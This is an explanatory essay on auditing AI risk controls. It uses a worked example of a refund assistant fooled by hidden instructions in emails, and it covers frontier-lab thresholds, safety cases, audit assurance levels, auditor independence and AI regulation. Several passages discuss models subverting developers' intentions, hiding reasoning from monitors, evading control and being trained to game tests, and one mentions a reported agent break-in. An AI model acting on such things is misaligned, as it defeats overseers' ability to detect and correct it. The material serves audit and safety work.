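The upper bound is about 7.6%. The shop's tolerance specifies 95% confidence, so the auditor uses the second row and the shop fails. The evidence is too weak to rule out losses above €2,500, though it doesn't establish that they will occur. With 12 successes in 400 attempts, also a 3% rate, the bound would fall to about 4.8% and the loss to €2,400, so the shop would pass. The shop should decide on the number of attempts in advance, because if it keeps testing until it passes, the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

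The tolerance should also specify whether €2,500 is an average or a maximum for any one year. If the true success rate were 4.5%, the average annual loss would be €2,250, but the loss would exceed €2,500 by chance in about one year in five.

The other inputs can be just as uncertain. At a 3% success rate, the shop reaches its limit after about 1,670 hostile emails, and attackers may well send more once they hear that some work. An attacker who finds wording that works every time needs only 50 emails to take €2,500.

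The calculation also relies on the €50 limit working everywhere. Suppose the shop opens a second inbox for business customers, whose refunds go through older payment software without the approval rule. The largest order there is €400. If 200 of the 1,000 hostile emails arrive in this inbox, the point estimate becomes:

800 × 3% × €50 + 200 × 3% × €400 = €3,600

The shop now fails even on the point estimate. If the attackers notice and all move to the business inbox, the estimate rises to €12,000 and the upper bound to about €30,000. The assistant is no easier to fool than before, and the red-team report would look the same. To find the problem, the auditor would have to test the approval rule on each channel before entering €50 in the calculation.

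### Risk grids

Many companies use a grid instead of a calculation. Someone chooses a level for likelihood and a level for impact, and the cell where the two meet gives the rating. Suppose the shop's grid has three levels of each. Likelihood is 1 for less than one event a year, 2 for one to ten, and 3 for more than ten. Impact is 1 for less than €100, 2 for €100 to €10,000, and 3 for anything above that. The shop multiplies the two:

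| Threat | Events a year | Loss per event | Loss a year | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, point estimate | 30 | €50 | €1,500 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Hidden instructions, upper bound | 76 | €50 | €3,800 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Parcels sent to the wrong address | 12 | €110 | €1,320 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Floods of requests that run up the supplier's bill | 9 | €9,000 | €81,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The grid ranks the stray parcels above the floods, even though the floods cost about sixty times as much. This is because each level covers a wide range and multiplying the levels treats ranks as quantities. The grid also gives hidden instructions the same score whether or not the shop meets its own limit.

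Owners can also improve a score without reducing the risk. If the shop records hidden instructions as four separate threats, one for each kind of wording, each succeeds seven or eight times a year. Each threat's likelihood and score then fall to 2, but the shop loses as much money as before. NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game measurements of risk, and a grid makes both easy.

Numerical estimates have the opposite weakness, since they can make a guess look like a measurement. If nobody knows how many hostile emails will arrive, a figure of €1,500 is no better than the guess behind it. A grid is reasonable for deciding which threats to examine first, especially when there is little data. To decide whether a risk is within a limit, the auditor should ask for low, central and high estimates, with the source of each. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high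 or low, so an owner shouldn't score an unmeasured threat as 1.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable AI models have to judge threats for which there is hardly any data. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts their situation with that of nuclear power plants. The US nuclear regulator quantifies the risk of a specific set of accidents that could damage a reactor core. For AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, there were no past cases or statistics to work from, and the concern was mostly about systems that did not exist yet.

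The developers therefore set limits mainly on capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It is easier to test than a probability of catastrophe, but it isn't a risk tolerance, so someone still has to judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective from July) has four such thresholds. One covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits to keeping its protections against this threat at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. For the whole industry, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide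 recommendations unilaterally, though its previous policy committed it to reducing risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

Checking Anthropic's threshold for automated research takes both measurement and judgement. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly causing much of the doubling. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, which an auditor could check against training records. But two competent people could disagree about whether automation plausibly played that large a part.

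OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. For a Critical model, the same condition also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

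The framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently". ailabwatch complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework commits OpenAI to little. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can also rest partly on opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites both test results and expert assessments for the conclusion that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. An auditor can check whether that work stopped.

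Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, published in April 2026, has Tracked and Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, reports that DeepMind's framework connects these levels to assessments of risk before and after safeguards, to safety cases and to a governance review.

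| Framework | What an auditor can test | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether a risk report appears every three to six months, whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it, whether the filters are as robust as promised | Whether a model helps "significantly", whether an argument is "strong" |
| OpenAI | Whether safeguards preceded deployment, or were in place during development for a Critical model; what the advisory group recommended and leadership decided | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
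| Google DeepMind | Whether the assessments and the review took place for each model that reached a level | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers the policy's main procedures, not substantive outcomes. A clean review would therefore show that Anthropic had followed those procedures, but not that the risk was low.

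Samadi offers a way to score the public documents. The auditor rates a claim from 0 to 4 in each of eight weighted categories and reports separately how much confidence the evidence deserves. The weights add up to 100. The category for safeguards and residual risk has the highest weight, 18, because many public safety claims fail there. A document that got zero in this category and full marks in the others would still score 82, so an auditor should not rely on the total alone.

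Developers may soon have more numerical thresholds. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the benchmarks would include perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. However, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so an outside auditor could compare them with the limit but couldn't verify them.

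The thresholds also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. An auditor should record which version of the framework applied on the date of each decision and check whether a developer relaxed a limit shortly before a model would have crossed it. Karnofsky thinks frequent revision is the best hope for such a young field and suggests judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve open questions.

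### Safety cases

Test results, settings, logs and approvals each cover part of the problem, and a safety case combines them into one argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests using it for decisions about developing or deploying AI systems.

A small safety case for the shop might have as its main claim that hidden instructions will cost no more than €2,500 a year. Four claims would support it:

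1. No more than 1,000 hostile emails arrive each year. The evidence is the mail log.
2. No more than 5% of them succeed. The evidence is the red-team report.
3. Each success costs no more than €50. The evidence is a test of the approval rule on every channel.
4. The shop would notice within a month if any of this changed. The evidence is its monitoring records.

The auditor first checks whether the main claim would follow if all four supporting claims were true. It would, since 1,000 × 5% × €50 is €2,500. The auditor then looks for evidence against each claim. The red-team report doesn't support the second claim, because the report's upper bound is 7.6%, and the business inbox disproves the third. In a traceability matrix, these would appear as two separate weaknesses, but the safety case shows that either one is enough to undermine the conclusion.

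On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, but not deployment. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

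An auditor could still test many of the recommendations. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. It also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists further items, including recorded dissents, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a check that the account of residual risk is complete. He considers the list good but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A developer could complete every item without having an argument for why the items are enough together.

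By November, OpenAI had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also brought in outside assessors, including Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

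These claims illustrate a serious objection to safety cases, which is that some premises are almost impossible to test. Apollo can search the records of internal use for attempts at subversion. If it finds none, either there were none or the models hid them, so the third claim relies on the fourth. To test the fourth, Apollo would have to show that nothing escaped detection. It can check whether monitors catch planted examples, but a model might hide its reasoning in a way that nobody anticipated.

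Defenders of safety cases can reply that deploying a model without one still relies on the premise that the developer would notice subversion, even if nobody writes it down. Anthropic accepts that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, but still wants a clear argument that others can check. I find this persuasive only if the developer acts when a premise turns out to be untestable, for example by restricting the model's tools until the conclusion no longer depends on that premise.

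Another objection is that the people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system, so they look for evidence in its favour. Under the UK AI Security Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted, a safety case must be "compelling", but a compelling argument can be wrong. The usual remedy is to have someone argue the other side. OpenAI's guidelines provide for dissents, and Anthropic commits in its policy to significant effort to investigate the case for risk. An auditor can check whether a dissent ever changed a decision. If every dissent is very short and dated the day of the approval, the process was probably a formality.

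### Compensating controls and signed acceptance

The shop can respond to its failed result by improving the filter, testing more, adding a compensating control or accepting the risk. A compensating control makes up for a weakness in another control. For example, the payment software could stop automatic refunds by email once they reach €200 in a month. After that, an employee would have to approve each one. Losses from automatic refunds then couldn't exceed €2,400 a year, even if every attack worked. The auditor would no longer need a precise success rate for the attacks, but would need to test the cap and check how well the employee recognises false claims.

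A monthly review of past refunds would be weaker, because it begins after the money has gone. If the shop recovers 40% of its losses, the upper bound falls from €3,800 to about €2,300, which is low enough to pass. The shop needs evidence for the 40%, however. In either case, the auditor checks that the compensating control addresses the same threat, covers every channel and is unlikely to fail at the same time as the original control. The auditor also counts the compensating control only from the day it started working.

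If the shop accepts the risk instead, someone with the authority to exceed the limit has to sign for it. An engineer can't accept €3,800 on behalf of a finance director who set the tolerance at €2,500. The record should name the threat, the estimated loss with its range, the reason for accepting it, an expiry date, and any events that would reopen the decision, such as a new model or a new inbox.

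Auditors should also add up the accepted risks. Ten managers might each reasonably accept a risk of €3,800, but the total is €38,000, and possibly no one has seen that figure. Exposing customers' addresses doesn't become acceptable because a manager signed off on it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the company's outside reviewers. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report when a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems already pose. This stricter rule makes sense because every developer could make the same argument while the total risk kept growing.

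### Grading a finding

An auditor grades each finding so that the owner knows what to fix first. The grade should reflect how much harm the weakness could allow, how easily someone could exploit it and whether a tested compensating control limits the damage. It shouldn't depend on whether anyone has exploited it yet. For the shop, the grades might be:

| Finding | Grade | Reason | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
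| The business inbox has no refund limit | Critical | Anyone who can send an email could exploit it, and expected losses could reach €12,000 a year | Stop its automatic refunds today |
| The upper bound for hidden instructions exceeds the tolerance | Moderate | Losses may be within the limit, but the evidence is too weak | Add the monthly cap or test again within 30 days |
| A signed acceptance of a €200 risk has expired | Minor | The risk is small and has not changed | Renew it at the next review |

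The second finding would be more serious if each successful attempt exposed a customer's address. Owners often ask for a lower grade because a repair is expensive, but the cost doesn't change how much harm the weakness could cause. The cost belongs in the decision to accept the risk, and the person who signs that decision has to justify it.

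## How much confidence does an audit give, and for how long?

An auditor who spends three days reading the shop's documents and one who spends three months testing its software could both report that the refund controls work. The second report deserves more trust, but a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which audit produced it. Auditors therefore need to state an assurance level. They also need to say which changes would make the conclusion out of date.

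### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The cost estimates for the levels are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access and scope | Reliance on the company's word | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, mostly through an API, and some internal information about it | Heavy | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
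| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems with a partial view inside, sample logs, staff interviews, wider company practices | Moderate: the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that nobody is deceiving them | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; millions of dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related messages | Slight: the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
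| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Almost none | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because an auditor at the lower two levels probably can't catch a company that sets out to deceive. An auditor at either level can catch mistakes, and at AAL-2 also negligence and cherry-picked test results. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

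To rule out a secret model, an auditor has to account for the company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If the declared training runs and customer traffic used 2.6 million, the other 400,000 were idle, wasted or spent on something undeclared. To find out which, the auditor needs records that the company can't falsify. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult, and AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove what it ran. AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit, and an oversight body to inspect it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

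For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which would get more work if developers followed this advice. The recommendation is still modest, since even a developer that passed at AAL-2 could be hiding something. These audit prices are many times the shop's worst estimate of refund fraud, so it would not make sense for the shop to buy one. But its auditor should be just as explicit about what they took on trust.

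### What three auditors could conclude

Suppose the shop's supplier claims that a filter checks every reply from every model it serves. Three auditors with different access examine the claim.

The first auditor has only a customer's access. She opens an account, sends 300 forbidden requests and gets 300 refusals. She can conclude, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of such requests would have succeeded through that account at that time. She can't tell whether the filter or the model's own training stopped the requests, or whether other customers' accounts have the filter at all.

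The second auditor can read internal documents and interview staff. He learns from the specification that the filter covers six products, and from an engineer that one large client has an exemption. The claim is probably false, which the first auditor could hardly have discovered. But if nobody had mentioned the exemption, he could have concluded only that the design was sound. Gomez and colleagues cite a review of this kind by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI. METR examined how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous, and made recommendations about the method without access to the model's weights.

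The third auditor can inspect models, logs and configurations. She compares the replies users received with the filter's recorded verdicts, turns the filter off to see how the model behaves without it, and checks that the version she tested is the one customers use. Only she can report that the filter ran on, say, 99.7% of replies in September.

The auditor still needs the interviews. Gomez and colleagues point to Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. The logs also cover only the systems she knows about. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing a company's most visible system while missing a riskier one, such as an internal tool with broader permissions.

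People often describe access as black-box (the evaluator sees only outputs), grey-box (some internal signals) or white-box (weights, architecture, training data and development documents), as defined in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). These terms describe access to the model, so an auditor with all the weights may still not know who can switch off the filter.

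If a company refuses access, the auditor should at least say how the refusal limits the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying auditors should draw an adverse inference when the company has no adequate justification for refusing. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide would benefit from showing as little as possible.

### Giving access securely

Some refusals are justified, because each person who can read a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that persists after the work ends. Google supported their project and, as a developer, has an interest in emphasising such risks. But they recommend ways to make access safer, including familiar principles such as least privilege and time limits, and they assign responsibility for security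 to both evaluators and developers.

According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a fixed period and at a limited rate. A company can also have auditors work in a clean room, an isolated environment where they can examine material but can't take it away, or restrict the most sensitive items to one or two people on the audit team.

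Auditors need to keep their tests secret too, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also prevent the developer from watching. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip, can protect both sides by running the tests on the model without revealing the tests to the developer or the model to the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that no customer used.

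In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked this kind of protected computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and audit protocols seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations. Auditors should disclose similar financial interests in their reports.

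### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The shop would probably choose its auditor, pay the bill and decide who sees the report. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the shop still decides who gets next year's contract.

Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors who compete for developers' business will end up selling quick, cheap approval. He is responding to a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom, under which governments would license private verifiers and developers who used them would gain some protection from lawsuits. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if an analyst wouldn't give a bundle the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency. Agencies that turned down business would have lost market share at once, while the penalties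 came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

Scholl finds similar weaknesses in financial auditing. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because they worry about consolidation. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

Brundage and colleagues share much of this concern and propose several remedies, including accrediting auditors, which should keep out incompetent ones. But accreditation doesn't answer Scholl's argument, because the government had certified the rating agencies too.

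An overseer of auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, would do more, because it could have a second auditor repeat some audits and could fine a careless firm or revoke its accreditation. If it repeated one audit in ten each year, a firm with 20 clients would have about an 88% chance of at least one repeat (1 − 0.9^20). A careless firm would then be penalized in months instead of a decade. The penalty would also have to cost the firm more than it earns by being lenient, which a fine like the one in the FTX case might not.

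The third remedy is to change who pays. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, though this incentive weakens for a catastrophe that would cost more than any insurer could pay. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which model works best and did not yet recommend one, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

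A regulator could also assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that the Fathom proposal relies on to produce better methods. But random assignment would mainly remove competition for the developers' favour, the kind that failed in 2008. An overseer could still reward good work by assigning more audits to firms whose results hold up when others repeat the audits.

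A common rule in other fields is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that worked only for six leading AI developers, in equal shares, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI. They also propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers. They want the board to receive the full report and the public to receive a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

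Internal auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. This suits a board that wants to know whether its controls work, but Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to be credible to outsiders.

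### Staff who talk to auditors

Interviews are of little use if employees are afraid to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at the software company Hugging Face.

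According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denies having shared the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it.

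OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the breach went beyond what the three described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

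Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to answer auditors' questions. An auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing with the company, before the interviews begin, on written rules for what staff may share. The auditor should also choose whom to interview and report how many people declined.

OpenAI has continued its work with METR, although the three researchers feared it would use their dismissal to end that work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the assessors can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

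OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations in the pilot seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In thezvi's view, the pilot and its choice of assessors are welcome but don't meet Altman's commitment.

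The access to models and code goes well beyond AAL-1, but the scope is narrower than the company-wide scope expected at AAL-2. The rule on employees is a particular weakness. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who approaches an auditor unprompted is likely to have something to report, and may not want the company to know.

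### When a conclusion lapses

A conclusion holds only under certain conditions, and the auditor should list them in the report. For the shop, the list might include these:

| The conclusion assumes that | It lapses when | What the auditor reopens |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant runs on the supplier's June model | The supplier updates or replaces the model | Tests of refusals and of attacks on the assistant |
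| The assistant has its current tools | The shop adds a tool or widens a permission | The threat register, then the controls on that tool |
| The tests cover the main known attacks | Someone publishes a new kind of attack | The filter tests, with the new attack added |
| The finance director accepts risks above the limit | The shop reorganises its management | The procedure for accepting risk |

Most events affect only part of the conclusion. A new model doesn't change the rule on refunds above €50, so the auditor doesn't need to test that rule again. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to work similarly, with an automatic flag or downgrade after a material change. They concede that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

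New threats are the easiest events to miss, because nothing in the audited system changes. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals were using its model in cyberattacks that people still directed closely. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues use this case to show how quickly an audit plan can come to focus on the wrong risks.

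Gomez and colleagues also compare how quickly evidence goes out of date. Evidence about a model does so fastest, because new jailbreaks and model designs keep appearing. Evidence about the surrounding system, such as access controls and logging, stays current longer, and evidence about governance stays current longest. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they have exceptions. For example, Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300, which can disrupt reporting lines well before the next annual audit.

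### Intervals, triggers and monitoring

Audits at fixed intervals take place even if nobody notices a change. High-risk areas are usually audited every year, which is reasonable for governance but too slow for models. If a developer replaces its main model every 110 days, an annual audit describes the current model for at most 30% of the year. Quarterly audits would help, but each takes weeks of engineers' time, so Gomez and colleagues reserve them for the highest-risk areas and for follow-up after serious incidents.

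An event trigger directs the audit to what has changed. A focused review after an incident or a new release can take six to eight weeks. But somebody has to recognise the event and report it, and the shop has already switched models once without reviewing its threats. A trigger also won't catch a gradual decline, such as an employee reading refund requests a little less carefully each month.

Continuous monitoring, in which software checks a control all the time, catches changes that nobody reported. It needs skilled staff and secure storage for large amounts of sensitive data. The monitoring software also needs checking, as does any software used to check it. The three approaches work best together. For example, the shop could review its governance every year, repeat its attack tests whenever the model or the tools change, and have software compare the payment log with the approvals every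 night.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating all auditing as a statistical problem. The auditor writes each requirement as a constraint, such as "no more than 5% of hostile emails obtain a refund", and keeps estimating the risk that the running system violates it. This gives a probability that changes as new data arrive, rather than the pass or fail of a conventional audit.

Suppose the shop sends its assistant 100 new test emails every week and investigates if 10 or more obtain a refund:

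| True success rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (within the limit) | 0.1% | About 22 years |
| 6% (just above it) | 8% | 13 weeks |
| 10% (well above it) | 55% | 2 weeks |

The monitor would quickly detect a disastrous update but might take three months to detect a slightly harmful one. If the shop lowered the alarm threshold to 8 successes, the monitor would detect the 6% rate in about four weeks on average. But if the true rate stayed at 3%, there would be about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The owner has to accept slower detection or more false alarms, or pay for more tests.

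These figures assume that every email has the same chance of success, but with real attackers and changing customers, that chance varies. Vadlamani and colleagues point to newer statistical methods, so far developed mainly for fairness, that can handle some of these changes. They also acknowledge that the true answer may arrive late or never. The shop knows which of its test emails deserved a refund, but it may not learn for weeks, if at all, that a real customer lied about a parcel.

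Defining the constraint can be harder still. The shop can count undeserved refunds, but a developer can't monitor a model for unsafe behaviour in this way until someone has defined it precisely enough to count. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much AI safety research assumes people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

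## Which laws, standards and agreements require the check?

The law probably doesn't require the shop to have its refund assistant audited. The laws and bills on checking documented threats against controls mostly cover the developers of the most capable models and systems that can seriously affect people's lives, such as the bank's loan model. For other owners, the demand for an audit usually comes from a customer who wants to see a certificate before signing a contract.

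The rules differ in which threats the owner must document, what it must show about its controls, who checks, how often, and what a good result means. Suppose a developer's framework, its published policy for managing severe risks, promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through 90% of the steps to a biological weapon. A new model manages 70%, so the developer adds no safeguards. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed its framework has to report that it did, while one who checks whether the framework is good enough would ask why the threshold is 90%. Most of the US rules for large developers call only for a check that the developer followed its framework.

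### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, including models that assess creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that builds the system, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse and any that come to light after release. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model, for example, would have to consider that the model might reject applicants from certain districts, and that an employee might use the credit score to screen job applicants.

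The provider's measures must leave an "acceptable" residual risk for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act gives no figure, so the provider has to choose a limit and justify it. The provider must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing the system against them. An auditor can therefore check whether the bank set its maximum error rate before it saw the results.

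The formal check is the conformity assessment, which verifies that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The provider does this assessment for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring. Outside bodies are involved for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but the Act does not require it every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a stricter rule in Vietnam, where high-risk systems must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and after significant changes.

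The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most capable ones can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show they comply. The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks on a similar scale.

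Each signatory writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and releases a model only if the model meets them. Before release, it sends a report on the risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified.

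Under the code, each signatory assesses at least once a year whether it has kept to its framework and whether the framework is still adequate for the risks. This is a weak check because the signatory assesses itself. The AI Office receives the assessment and can object, but it has to notice the problem in a document written by the company it supervises. The EU went further for online platforms. As Cooley points out, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits.

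### Illinois SB 315

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The law, known as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

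These developers must document catastrophic risks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*, explain that this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

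- give expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A developer could therefore leave out a break-in that would cost the victim $5 million. It could also leave out a slow fraud that would take $10 from each of 200 million people, if every theft counts as a separate incident.

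The developer must publish a framework that covers its risk thresholds, the safeguards it applies, the protection of unreleased model weights and its response to incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of models that the developer uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state a summary of those internal risks.

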